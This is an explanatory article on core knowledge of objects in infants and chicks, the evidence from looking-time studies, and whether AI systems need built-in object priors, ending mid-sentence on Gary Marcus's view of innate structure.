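# Core knowledge of objects and physical interaction: is it a missing ingredient in AI?

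## What is core knowledge, and why is it called missing from AI?

In developmental psychology, core knowledge is a small set of mental systems, present very early in life, that people use to represent objects, space, number and other agents. Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, and her colleagues proposed the idea to explain how infants learn so fast about a world they have barely seen. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have since come to disagree about the part that deals with objects. Many think that current AI systems lack it and that general intelligence, the ability to handle almost any kind of task, depends on it.

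When a ball rolls across a table, goes behind a screen and does not come out, an adult assumes that it is still there and that lifting the screen will reveal it. If there is a wall behind the screen, the adult expects the ball to be resting against its near side. Infants a few months old seem to expect much the same. A computer system could make several mistakes here. Asked how many balls are on the table, it might count only those visible in the last picture. Asked to fill in the region behind the screen, it might show bare table. Asked to continue the film, it might let the ball pass through the wall. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, call errors of that last kind characteristic of programs that generate video.

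### The core systems and the rules for objects

Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, lists six core knowledge systems: places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. She puts them between perception and belief because they work automatically and without awareness, like vision, but concern things nobody can see directly, as beliefs do, such as the solidity of an object nobody has touched. She holds that they function at birth, are shared by other animals, and stay in use throughout life.

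The list of core knowledge systems has grown, but every version includes objects. In *Initial knowledge*, Spelke (1994) named four domains (physics, psychology, number and geometry). In *Core systems in human cognition*, Kinzler and Spelke (2007) described four systems and "hints of a fifth" for social partners.

The object system is also narrow. Kinzler and Spelke report that infants can represent only about three objects at a time and that the system does not cover things like piles of sand. It also leaves out some basic physics. In the experiments Spelke described in 1994, six-month-olds reacted when an object violated continuous motion but not when it violated inertia, and young infants may not know that falling things drop to a surface. So an AI system that misjudges whether a leaning tower will fall does not necessarily lack core knowledge.

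Five terms do most of the work in this field.

| Term | Expectation | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | An object still exists, somewhere in particular, while it is out of sight | Keys in a closed drawer are still in the drawer |
| Continuity | Objects move on connected paths, with no gaps in space or time | A train cannot reach the far end of a tunnel without passing through the middle |
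| Cohesion | Objects hold together and keep their boundaries as they move | Lifting a mug by its handle brings the whole mug and leaves the table behind |
| Solidity | Objects do not pass through one another | A ball rolling down a ramp stops at a wall |
| Contact | Objects affect one another's motion only by touching | A parked toy car moves when another car bumps it, and not before |

These five principles overlap. In 1994 Spelke defined continuity as motion on connected and *unobstructed* paths, which includes solidity, so a ball that slides through a wall breaks the same rule as a ball that jumps across a gap. Her later account lists solidity separately, as do most tests of AI. Permanence is also close to continuity, since an object that stopped existing behind a screen and later started again would have a gap in its path. Contact is the least strict of the five. Liu and Xu (2025), in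 *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, point out that magnets and remote controls are everyday exceptions.

Permanence is easy to confuse with tracking, which is following an object while it stays in view. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, give the example of a hand that closes over a coin. If the hand moves, the coin moves with it, out of sight. This is why the definition includes "somewhere in particular". A system that recorded only that a coin had been in the scene could not locate it.

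### What a prior is, and where it can lie

A prior, or inductive bias, is whatever a learner brings to its data that makes it favour some conclusions over others. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell, quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), defines it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy case in which a learner is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess which other strings are. Learners with different priors can make different guesses that fit this example. One guesses "3,4 -> 5" because it treats the characters as points on the number line. Another guesses "3,4 -> 3" because it favours strings that share characters with the example.

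The ball behind the screen poses the same problem. Footage of balls going behind screens and coming out again fits equally well with each ball continuing to exist behind the screen or with it ceasing to exist at one edge and an identical ball coming into existence at the other.

Every learner needs priors. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that a neural network with more adjustable numbers than data points has infinitely many settings that match its training data exactly but disagree everywhere else. The design of the network and its training determine which of these settings it learns. People who oppose object priors in AI are therefore asking for more general priors.

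A prior about objects can be built into a network's architecture, the way its parts fit together. In *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) built an object-centric model called PLATO. It stores a scene as eight separate entries, often called slots, with one entry of sixteen numbers per object. For comparison, they built "flat" networks, one of which stored the whole scene as a single list of 128 numbers. Slots make it easier to learn facts about one object at a time, but they don't specify that balls persist.

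It can also lie in the training objective, the task on which the designers score the network as it learns. V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, learns by inferring patches of video that are hidden for the whole clip. The network can then often infer a patch from its visible neighbours at the same instant, without using earlier frames. Xie and Alanwar also trained versions with the same architecture in which a patch disappears partway through the clip, so that what was there a moment earlier becomes useful.

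Designers can also write the knowledge in explicitly. Xie and Alanwar cite ADEPT, a 2019 model built to keep an estimate of each object's state while the object is out of sight.

"Building in" knowledge is ambiguous because training data can also be a source of prior knowledge. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) describes a scheme that counts the data as one of four stages at which prior knowledge can enter a learning system. A network's priors act on the data it is learning from, and what it learns then serves as a prior for later learning. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) cites an experiment in which a network learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples when earlier training had set its starting weights, while the same architecture needed roughly 20,000 without that training. In the narrow sense, "building in" means that designers supply the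 knowledge through architecture, objective or explicit content instead of leaving it to the training data.

Priors also vary in strength. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a 2026 reply to critics about language models, says that the biases of large neural networks resemble preferences that evidence can shift more than hard limits on what a learner can conclude. Human expectations about objects can shift too, at least for events on a screen. Liu and Xu showed adults and four- to six-year-olds a few animations in which objects passed through walls or switched hiding places. Both groups began to predict more such events, though the children did so less consistently. An object prior in a machine could also be open to revision.

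### Innate, or learned early

Innate knowledge develops without learning from the relevant experience, though it may take time after birth to mature. Infants can also learn from that experience early, so a four-month-old's expectation that the ball is behind the screen could be innate or learned. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) acknowledge in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* that such findings typically reveal little about how infants come to have an expectation.

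Spelke argues that core knowledge is innate, and in 1994 she gave two main reasons. The first is that infants reason in line with continuous existence before they reason in line with gravity and inertia. If they learned these principles from experience, we would expect the opposite order. The effects of gravity and inertia are everywhere in an infant's experience, while continuous existence is much harder to observe, because things go out of sight and come into it each time infants shift their gaze. Her second reason is that a learner who cannot yet pick objects out of a scene cannot learn about them. *Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* instead states that the ability to keep a hidden object in mind is not innate and that infants acquire it at around five months. The age alone does little to settle the question, since an innate capacity can also mature late.

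Spelke's point about picking out objects applies most directly to machines. It suggests that a network that can't separate objects from their surroundings will struggle to learn how objects behave, and engineers can test that. In the main version of PLATO, the dataset supplied the objects' outlines and matched them from frame to frame, so the network learned how objects behave without having to find them.

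### Testing for an expectation

Infants cannot say what they expect, so psychologists use a method called violation of expectation. They show an infant a possible event (the screen lifts and the ball is resting against the wall) and a matched impossible one (the ball is on the far side of the wall). If infants look longer at the impossible event, and controls rule out simpler explanations such as novelty, the researchers conclude that the infants expected something else. The method has critics, including Paulus (2022), who argues that psychologists should stop using it.

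For machines, the counterpart of looking time is a surprise score: the model's prediction error on a video. Piloto and colleagues compared each predicted frame with the real one, pixel by pixel, and added up the squared errors over the whole video. Their videos came in sets of two possible and two impossible ones. If S_pos and S_imp are the summed errors for the two kinds, the model passes on a set when S_imp is larger than S_pos, and the size of the effect is

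(S_imp − S_pos) / (S_imp + S_pos).

Dividing by the total adjusts for scenes that are harder to predict even when nothing impossible happens, such as those with fast objects. The impossible videos were spliced from pieces of the possible ones, so every frame and every pair of neighbouring frames occurred in both, and a model could not pass by spotting one odd frame. "Surprise" here is only a label for the error and implies nothing about what the machine feels.

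Four kinds of system come up in these debates, and the same gap would look different in each. A multimodal language model takes images or video as well as text and answers in text, so researchers can ask it where the ball is. A video predictor fills in hidden or future parts of a video, either as pixels or as internal features. When it works with features, a part called the encoder turns the visible video into features, and a part called the predictor infers the features of what is hidden. A video generator produces new video from a prompt, an image or an opening clip, and people can see whether the ball comes back. An acting agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, has to do something with the ball, such as fetch it. Researchers often call video predictors and video generators world models, meaning learned models of how a scene will change, often as a result of actions.

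### Three claims in one phrase

To call object knowledge a missing ingredient in AI is to make three claims at once:

1. AI lacks this knowledge.
2. The lack matters, because a system without the knowledge would fall short of general intelligence.
3. Building it in, in the narrow sense, is the remedy, and a better one than leaving it to the training data.

Any one of these three claims can be true while the other two are false. A system might lack object knowledge and still reach general intelligence by a route no infant takes, in which case the lack is harmless and needs no remedy. Or general intelligence might require object knowledge, but systems might learn it from large amounts of ordinary video, so they don't lack it and nobody has to build it in. The claim about the remedy can also be true alone, if it is read as advice on how best to supply the knowledge to a system that starts without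 it. Even if large models have already learned object knowledge and general intelligence doesn't require it, a company with little data could still do best by building it into a warehouse robot.

Researchers accept some of these claims and reject others. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, argue that language models lack core knowledge and that this makes their more advanced skills brittle. But they find nothing in the architecture that would prevent a model from acquiring it, and they propose training on a large body of synthetic data modelled on psychologists' tasks. They also quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who wrote in 2019 that designers should stop building ways of thinking about space, objects or agents into AI, and build in only general methods that can discover such things. Someone who agrees with Sutton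 can still grant that today's systems lack object knowledge and badly need it. Piloto and colleagues come closer to holding all three claims. They wrote in 2022 that "something fundamental is still missing" from AI, called intuitive physics essential to all practical action, and put separate object codes into their network as part of the answer.

The claim that AI's lack of core knowledge matters is the hardest to pin down. Zhang and colleagues suggest that failures of permanence and solidity could be "upstream" of other failures, because a generator that lets objects pass through each other cannot show a proper collision. This is plausible for video, but extending it to general intelligence requires the further premise that abstract skills depend on simple physical ones. Luo and colleagues defend such a premise for humans but admit that it applies to machines only if machine minds are built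 up in a similar way.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. If a model's surprise score stays flat when the ball vanishes, that is some evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge matters. To support building the knowledge in, researchers need a comparison like the one between PLATO and the flat networks, which learned from the same videos but had no separate entries for objects. Even if PLATO clearly did better, a flat network might still catch up with more data.

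## What do infants know about objects, and how good is the evidence?

Psychologists think infants a few months old have expectations about hidden objects, mainly because of how long the infants look at things. Earlier research, which relied on what infants do with their hands, suggested that these expectations appear later and develop more slowly.

### Piaget and the search for hidden toys

Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who first studied object permanence in infants, thought that children construct it over their first two years by acting on things. His main evidence was that infants younger than about nine months don't search for hidden objects. If an adult covers an attractive toy with a cloth, they don't try to lift the cloth, though they can lift cloths and grasp toys. Piaget concluded that the toy no longer exists for them. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon,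 Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) quotes his description of such a toy as "a mere image which reenters the void as soon as it vanishes".

Piaget knew that infants younger than about nine months sometimes behave as if hidden things persist. For example, an infant who loses sight of a moving object will look further along its path. But Piaget thought the infant was only continuing an action already under way, and pointed out that if this fails, the infant tries nothing else. At around nine months, when a ball rolls behind a cushion, the infant lifts the cushion, pulls it aside or gropes behind it, which suggests that the infant now treats the ball as having a location of its own.

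Even then, infants make a mistake called the A-not-B error. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. Then the adult hides it in place B, within easy reach and as the infant watches, but the infant searches at A. Most infants stop making this error by about twelve months. Piaget took this to mean that the infant's idea of where the toy is still depends on what the infant did to get it before.

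Other explanations of the error include poor memory for places and trouble suppressing a reach that has worked several times. Linda Smith and Esther Thelen found that ten-month-olds who would normally make the error could search correctly if they were standing rather than sitting when the toy was hidden at B. Standing up presumably doesn't teach an infant anything about where toys go, so the error must depend at least partly on the control of reaching. Infants also do better when tested by looking than by reaching. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* recounts that eight-month-olds look longer when someone retrieves an object from the wrong one of two places, while nine-month-olds often still reach to the wrong one.

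### Tests that need no reaching

To get a toy from under a cloth, an infant has to move the cloth and then grasp the toy. Piaget himself had found that infants only start to chain actions like this at about nine months, so younger infants' failure to search might have little to do with what they know about objects. Psychologists therefore wanted tests that don't involve the hands.

Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, repeatedly showed four-month-olds a rod sliding from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. They continued until the infants had habituated, meaning that their looking time had halved. Then they took the block away and showed either a complete rod or two short rods with a gap where the block had been. Infants who had seen the two visible ends as parts of one object should find the broken rod less familiar. The 16 infants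 did look much longer at the broken rod, and regained no interest in the complete one. Another 16, who had first seen the top end move while the bottom end stayed still, looked about equally at both.

In further experiments where the rod did not move, infants gave no sign of seeing it as connected, even when its ends matched in colour and lined up. So four-month-olds seem to use shared motion to decide what belongs to one object. This is evidence of something like cohesion, but not of permanence, because part of the rod was always in view.

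Baillargeon and her co-authors hid the whole object. They used a screen hinged to the floor like a drawbridge, and habituated 21 infants, about five and a half months old on average, to the screen swinging back and forth through a full 180 degrees. Then they stood a yellow box behind it. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box were gone, and then came back to reveal the box standing where it had been. (The experimenters did this with a one-way mirror and a second, identical screen.)

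An infant who had forgotten about the box should look longer at the shorter swing, since the full swing was already familiar. The infants looked longer at the full swing. To check whether they simply preferred big movements, the experimenters tested 22 other infants with the box beside the screen's path, where both swings were possible, and found no overall preference. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) later reported the same result at four and a half months, and at three and a half months among infants who habituated quickly.

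The screen experiment tests permanence and solidity together, because the full swing is impossible only if the box is still there and the screen cannot pass through it. Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1992), in *Origins of knowledge*, tested solidity and continuity with falling balls. In one experiment, four-month-olds watched a ball drop behind a screen and then saw it lying on the floor. The experimenters then added a shelf above the floor and dropped the ball again. When the screen lifted, infants looked longer if the ball was on the floor beneath the shelf than if it was on the shelf. But they did not look longer at balls that violated gravity, such as one that stopped in mid-air. Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994), in *Early knowledge of object motion*, found that infants' knowledge of inertia also lags behind their knowledge of continuity.

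Even infants' knowledge of solidity is patchy. In *Infants' Knowledge About Occlusion and Containment Events*, Hespos and Baillargeon (2001) lowered a tall object behind a screen or into a container until it was almost entirely hidden. This was possible when the screen or container was tall, but when it was short, the object should have stuck out at the top.

| Event and age | Looking at possible event | Looking at impossible event |
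|---|---|---|
| Behind an occluder, 4.5 months | 26.7 seconds | 34.2 seconds |
| Inside a container, 4.5 months | 31.7 seconds | 30.1 seconds |
| Inside a container, about 7.5 months | 35.2 seconds | 44.5 seconds |

Infants thus noticed the violation behind a screen about three months before they noticed it in a container, though the two scenes look much alike from the front and the same rule about height applies to both. Goldman and Wang (2019) report that later research has also found that infants use height better with occluders than with containers. This gap shouldn't exist if infants had a single rule that solid things can't share a space and applied it to everything they saw.

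### Surprise or novelty?

These conclusions depend on what longer looking means. The psychologist Marshall Haith argued in 1998 that his colleagues were too quick to treat it as evidence of knowledge when simple perceptual preferences might explain it. Infants often look longer at something new, but they may look longer at something familiar if they have not finished taking it in. In the screen experiment, the impossible event was also the familiar swing, so a preference for the familiar could explain the longer looking.

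Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, turned this into a model. Let C be the effect on looking time of a change in the screen's swing since habituation, so that C is positive for infants who prefer novelty and negative for those who prefer the familiar. Let P be the effect of an event's being impossible. The model adds each effect when it is present and subtracts it when it is absent. For infants habituated to the full swing, this gives

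looking at impossible event − looking at possible event = 2P − 2C.

The original positive difference could therefore come from surprise (P above zero) or from a preference for the familiar (C below zero), and the original design can't separate the two. So Bogartz and his co-authors habituated each of 36 infants to one of three events: the full swing without a box, the short swing up to a box, or the impossible swing. They then tested every infant on all three events and on a short swing without a box.

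They found no sign of P. Adding P to the model explained almost nothing that familiarity and novelty had not. The 12 infants tested under the original conditions looked for 13.9 seconds at the impossible event and 18.7 seconds at the possible one. This is the reverse of the 1985 result, though the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, infants who had seen fewer familiarisation trials were more likely to prefer the familiar swing, as the account predicts. Cara Cashon and Leslie Cohen reached a similar conclusion in the same year from a test of eight-month-olds.

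This is a serious problem for the screen experiment, but familiarity doesn't explain everything about it. The full swing was just as familiar to the infants who saw the box out of the way, and they showed no overall preference for it. However, the 1985 paper tests the preference in each group separately and reports no direct test of the difference between the groups. Infants in the control group who saw the full swing first also looked longer at it on the first pair of trials. Bogartz and his co-authors divided infants into those who preferred familiar swings and those who preferred new ones, and the first group reproduced the original result. But they sorted the infants partly by their looking at the same events they were trying to explain, which weakens their argument. The screen experiment is best treated as inconclusive by itself.

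The case that infants have real expectations about objects is stronger when it rests on many experiments. In *Great expectations*, Stahl and Kibbe (2022) reply to critics that a perceptual explanation is easy to find for any one study but much harder to find for the whole pattern of results. They cite an experiment in which six-month-olds looked longer when a doll's face was hidden and a ball was revealed, or the reverse. Infants did not react to the switch when the face was upside down, though the shape and colour changed just as much. Stahl and Kibbe also cite measures other than looking time. When one of two hidden objects goes missing, for instance, infants' brain activity resembles the activity associated with detecting errors. They accept that some findings fail to replicate, mainly citing studies of infants' understanding of other people's false beliefs.

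Infants' behaviour after an impossible event is also hard to explain by familiarity. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, tested 110 eleven-month-olds in four experiments. In the first, some infants saw a toy either stop at a wall or seem to pass through it, and others saw a toy reappear either where it had been hidden or behind a different screen. Every infant had ten seconds to look at the outcome. An experimenter then waved the toy while a sound such as a squeak played, and later tested whether the infants looked towards that toy when they heard the sound again. They did so after impossible events, but showed no evidence of having learned the sound after possible ones.

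Two further experiments tested simpler explanations. After an impossible event, a new sound did not draw infants to the toy, so they hadn't just been staring at something odd. They also didn't learn the sound of a new toy that the experimenter brought in after the violation, so they weren't just more alert. In the last experiment, infants could play with the toys. Those who had seen a toy pass through a wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen a toy hang in the air tended to drop it. Perez and Feigenson (2022) found that infants no longer preferred such a toy once they had seen an explanation, such as a hole in the wall.

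Banging is a sensible way to test whether a toy is solid, and it's hard to see why visual novelty would lead infants to bang toys in one case and drop them in the other. However, each group had only ten infants, and the comparison for dropping narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The infants were also eleven months old, and they treated floating toys much as they treated toys that went through walls. Four-month-olds don't seem surprised by floating, so an expectation acquired late can apparently produce the same behaviour as an early one.

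### Pooled results and newer tests

In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months. Co-author Shari Liu told OneNeuro (2024), a neuroscience initiative at Johns Hopkins University, that the aim was to find out whether babies who stare at a floating ball are responding to a new sight or to a breach of physics. For each study, the team calculated how much longer infants looked at the unexpected event than at the expected one. To measure the effect of a new sight alone, they also calculated how much longer infants looked at the expected event than at the last habituation trial.

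Both effects were real and about equally small: 2.1 seconds for unexpectedness and 1.7 seconds for visual novelty, or 0.29 and 0.24 in standardised units. They also varied with different factors. Infants who had habituated more strongly reacted more to new sights but not to unexpected events. Older infants reacted less to unexpected events, but their response to new sights was no smaller. If looking at unexpected events were only a reaction to novelty, the same factors should have predicted both effects.

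That counts against the strongest version of the novelty objection. But most of the papers in the analysis were about people and other agents, so it provides less evidence about solidity than its size suggests. Some small or negative results may also have gone unpublished. One standard test found signs of this, and another did not.

Newer measures have produced mixed results. Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, measured the pupils of 21 infants aged nine to ten months, since pupils might widen with surprise. Their preregistered analysis found no difference between expected and unexpected outcomes for solidity, cohesion, number or action, but a study this small would usually miss an effect as small as the one for looking time. An earlier study, *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds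 spontaneously represent occluded objects*, found that pupils reacted to a vanished object at eighteen months but not at ten. Either pupils are a poor measure of infants' surprise or younger infants do not keep hidden objects in mind as reliably as the classic experiments imply.

Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, compared six-month-olds' responses to a plainly new object and to one that the experimenters had secretly swapped for another. The infants looked longer in both cases, so looking time alone did not separate novelty from a broken expectation. But they looked at other people more after the secret swap, which showed that they had detected something wrong. *ManyBabies 5* (The ManyBabies 5 Team) describes a large study, planned by a group of laboratories, of when infants prefer familiar sights and when they prefer new ones. The study would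 help researchers interpret the older experiments, though it would not repeat them.

### Why do infants who look correctly fail to reach?

If five-month-olds do know that the box is behind the screen, it is puzzling that they don't start lifting a cloth to get a hidden toy until three or four months later. Baillargeon and her co-authors doubted that forgetting was the reason, because the infants in their experiment had to remember the box for at least three seconds, and few search tasks require much longer. They thought it more likely that the infants could not yet combine two actions.

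Yuko Munakata and colleagues tested that explanation in 1997. They trained seven-month-olds to use two-step actions to get a toy that was out of reach. The infants learned to do this when they could see the toy but mostly failed when it was hidden, even though the steps were the same. So difficulty combining actions cannot be the whole explanation.

Munakata proposed instead that knowledge of a hidden object comes in degrees. An infant's brain may keep a weak signal for a hidden toy, enough to notice something wrong when a screen seems to swing through it but not enough to guide a reach. The signal gets stronger with experience. To show that this could work, her group built a small neural network that learned by predicting its next visual input, and its internal signal for hidden objects gradually strengthened as it learned. Her proposal would also fit an older finding that five-month-olds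 reach for an object after the lights go out, since nothing else is in view to compete with a weak memory. But Baillargeon's group pointed out that the infants might just be finishing a reach they had already started.

On this account, the age at which infants show object permanence depends on how strong a representation the task requires, so there is no single age at which they acquire it.

### Is the knowledge innate?

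"Innate" can mean several things. *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge* (Spelke, 1998) separates the question of what children know before they first encounter the objects of that knowledge from questions about what stays constant as they grow, what is the same in all cultures, and what people can change by effort. Looking times at four months can't settle even the first question, so *Origins of Knowledge* argues for studying animals that can see and move about soon after birth.

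Researchers favour domestic chicks. A newly hatched chick imprints on the first conspicuous object it sees, normally its mother, meaning that it becomes attached to the object and follows it. This makes testing simple, because a chick that has imprinted on a red ball will look for it. Researchers can also control everything the chick has seen, which, as *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* notes, nobody can ethically do with a human infant.

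Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara raised chicks alone with a small object and got them used to rejoining it after it moved behind one of two identical screens. In the test, the object disappeared and the chicks had to choose between two screens that differed in height, width or slant, only one of which could have been hiding it. They consistently chose that one. Even chicks that had never been able to touch or peck the object did this, which is evidence against Piaget's view that such knowledge has to come from handling things. The chicks had seen the object go behind screens before the test, so they could have learned that it persists, but it is harder to see how they could have learned which sizes of screen would hide it.

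A 2024 experiment from Justin Wood's laboratory, with Spelke as a co-author, tried to fill that gap. The researchers raised newborn chicks in chambers where the only objects were on video screens. Some chicks never saw one object hide another, and they still passed tests of object permanence. Others saw objects disappear in one hiding place and reappear from another, thousands of times, and never saw a normal disappearance. These chicks still searched as if objects stayed where they were hidden, just like chicks raised with normal events. This is the best evidence that an animal can have object permanence without learning it from watching things disappear.

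*Thinking chickens* reports that two-day-old chicks pass some tests with fully hidden objects and fail others. For example, they have trouble working out where a ball has come to rest from the direction it was moving when it went out of sight. Wood's laboratory has also found that experience strongly affects a different ability, object recognition. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*, chicks raised with one virtual object could recognise it if it had ordinary surfaces but not if it was a line drawing. Chicks may therefore expect objects to persist without having to learn this, but still need the right kind of visual experience to recognise them.

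How far this applies to humans is uncertain. Chicks walk within hours of hatching and need to follow their mother at once, while human babies can't move around on their own for months. Human perception of objects also seems to change in early infancy. In 1990 Alan Slater and colleagues gave newborns a version of the moving-rod test, and the newborns responded as though they had seen two separate pieces, whereas four-month-olds see one rod. Babies may learn to see the two ends as one object, or they may be born with the ability but not yet see the motion well enough to use it.

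The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a debate on these questions in 2024, with a summary of Spelke's book *What Babies Know*, 25 commentaries and her reply. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) praise the evidence in the book but object to calling core knowledge innate, which they say leaves out the developmental process that produces it. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, accept that the evidence supports innate concepts but think that Spelke's six systems are too few.

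Moore and Lewkowicz are right that "innate" does not name a mechanism. Even if chicks need no experience of hidden objects to know that objects persist, some process builds their brains that way, and it may include neural activity before hatching. But the experiments do rule out the explanation that chicks infer permanence from seeing things disappear and come back. *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) lists the questions the commentators raised, starting with the origins of knowledge and then the form it takes in the mind.

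### What form does the knowledge take?

Most developmental psychologists now agree that infants have some expectations about hidden objects well before nine months, and that these expectations appear at different ages for different kinds of event. A minority, including Bogartz and his colleagues, still doubt that infants have such expectations that early. The majority disagree among themselves about the nature of these expectations.

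Baillargeon argues in *Innate Ideas Revisited* (2008) that continuity and cohesion both follow from one principle of persistence, roughly that objects go on existing and keep their properties. She explains infants' uneven performance by proposing that they can apply the principle only to details they have taken in. At four and a half months they take in an object's height when it goes behind a screen but not when it goes into a container, so they miss violations involving height in containers. Munakata's account does not assume such a principle. On that account, infants could do better with screens simply because they have had more practice with them and so form stronger representations of what is behind them.

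An AI system that detects an impossible event involving a screen but misses one involving a container has done no worse than a four-month-old infant, so its failure with the container is weak evidence that it lacks core knowledge.

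## Why might general intelligence need built-in knowledge of objects?

Even if infants are born with expectations about objects, machines might not need them, just as aeroplanes fly without copying birds. Researchers who want to give machines object knowledge therefore argue more generally that it would let a system learn from less data, that more advanced concepts build on it, and that tests can't compare machines with people fairly unless both start with it.

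### Learning from less data

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared human players with DQN, a program that learned Atari games from the pixels and the score. In one game, Frostbite, the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DQN played for the equivalent of 924 hours and still did less than a tenth as well as a professional player who had practised for about two hours. Later versions nearly caught up with the professional, but only after hundreds of hours of play. Two of the paper's authors scored about as well as the professional after watching two minutes of expert play and practising for at most 20 minutes.

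Lake and his co-authors suspected that people quickly see the screen as a set of objects that move and interact, while DQN probably does not. These programs are about ten years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the argument doesn't depend on the scores.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because people come to a new game with years of experience and DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said their point was that people learn so fast because they never start from scratch. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the head start is innate or comes from experience.

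A standard result in learning theory shows how much a head start can be worth. Imagine that a learner has to choose from a finite set of candidate rules, H, one of which is always right. It sees m randomly chosen examples and picks any rule that fits them all. If

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same source.

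To prove the bound, we call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

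Suppose that a rule for predicting where balls will go consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, so there are 2^100 candidates. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the bound is 20 × (69.3 + 3.0), or about 1,447 examples. If a correct prior settles 90 of the choices in advance, only 2^10 candidates remain and the bound falls to 20 × (6.9 + 3.0), or about 199. Each choice that the prior settles saves about 14 examples. (These numbers are enough for a guarantee, and a learner may do well with far fewer.)

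The calculation assumes that the true rule is still among the candidates. Suppose the designers build in the rule that nothing passes through a barrier, and the machine then watches things fall onto a metal grating. Solid objects stop, but water runs through. If one in five of the things that fall is a liquid, every rule the machine can consider is wrong in at least a fifth of cases, and increasing the number of examples from 200 to 200 million won't change that. Infants don't seem to be stuck with such a rule. Lake and his co-authors cite evidence that infants expect liquids, but not solid objects, to go through barriers.

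A prior can avoid this problem by ranking rules instead of excluding them. Suppose the designers give each rule a weight, with the weights summing to one, and the learner picks the highest-weighted rule that fits its examples. The bound then holds with ln(1/w) in place of ln|H|, where w is the weight of the true rule. If the prior gives the true rule a weight of 2^−10, the learner again needs 199 examples. If the prior is badly mistaken and gives it only 2^−120, the learner needs 1,724, which is 277 more than the 1,447 it would need if it treated all 2^100 rules equally. If the prior had excluded the true rule, no amount of data would let the learner find it.

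However, any correct narrowing of the candidates improves the bound, whether or not it has to do with objects. The "no free lunch" theorem, which people on this side of the debate often cite, isn't specific to objects either. According to the theorem, all learning methods do equally well when their results are averaged over every possible problem. That is another reason why every learner needs priors, but the theorem doesn't establish which ones. The narrowing could also come from earlier training instead of design.

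In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offers evidence that successful AI systems contain more built-in knowledge than their makers admit. He has long criticised systems that start with very little structure. His main example in the paper is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind said had mastered the board game Go "starting *tabula rasa*", or as a blank slate. Marcus points out that the programmers supplied the rules, the layout of the board and a method for searching through possible moves and replies. They also built in the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. And they used convolution, a network design that applies the same pattern detector at every point on the board, so that a pattern learned in one corner can be recognised in another.

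Unlike AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Atari program had no built-in rules and no search. Marcus infers that this extra structure partly explains why AlphaGo Zero played Go so well, though he assumes without testing that the Atari program would have failed at Go. He also admits that his case for adding innate knowledge is weaker than his case that these systems aren't blank slates, because nobody had searched systematically for the kinds of knowledge that help across many problems. None of AlphaGo Zero's built-in structure concerns solid things that persist when hidden, so the example supports building in priors that suit the task, which may or may not include priors about objects.

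### A foundation for later learning

Lake and colleagues call children's early abilities "start-up software". They focus on intuitive physics, which includes the expectation that objects persist and are solid, and intuitive psychology, the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. An ability that appears early is available whenever a child learns something harder, and Lake and colleagues think that the earlier it appears, the more likely later learning is to depend on it.

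"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" also illustrates this with the game Frostbite, where a bear appears in later levels. A player who sees the game as a set of separate objects can learn about the bear and keep everything they already know. The paper predicted that DQN would need retraining even if only the objects' colours changed. People can also take on new goals immediately, such as getting the lowest possible score or touching each ice floe exactly once.

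Lake and his co-authors stress that they are "agnostic" about whether these abilities are innate, learned or both. They also limit their claims to AI inspired by human thinking, and call other approaches perfectly reasonable. So their paper supports the claim that object knowledge matters for humanlike learning, but they do not claim that designers have to build it in.

Marcus does want more built in. He writes cognition as a function of four things,

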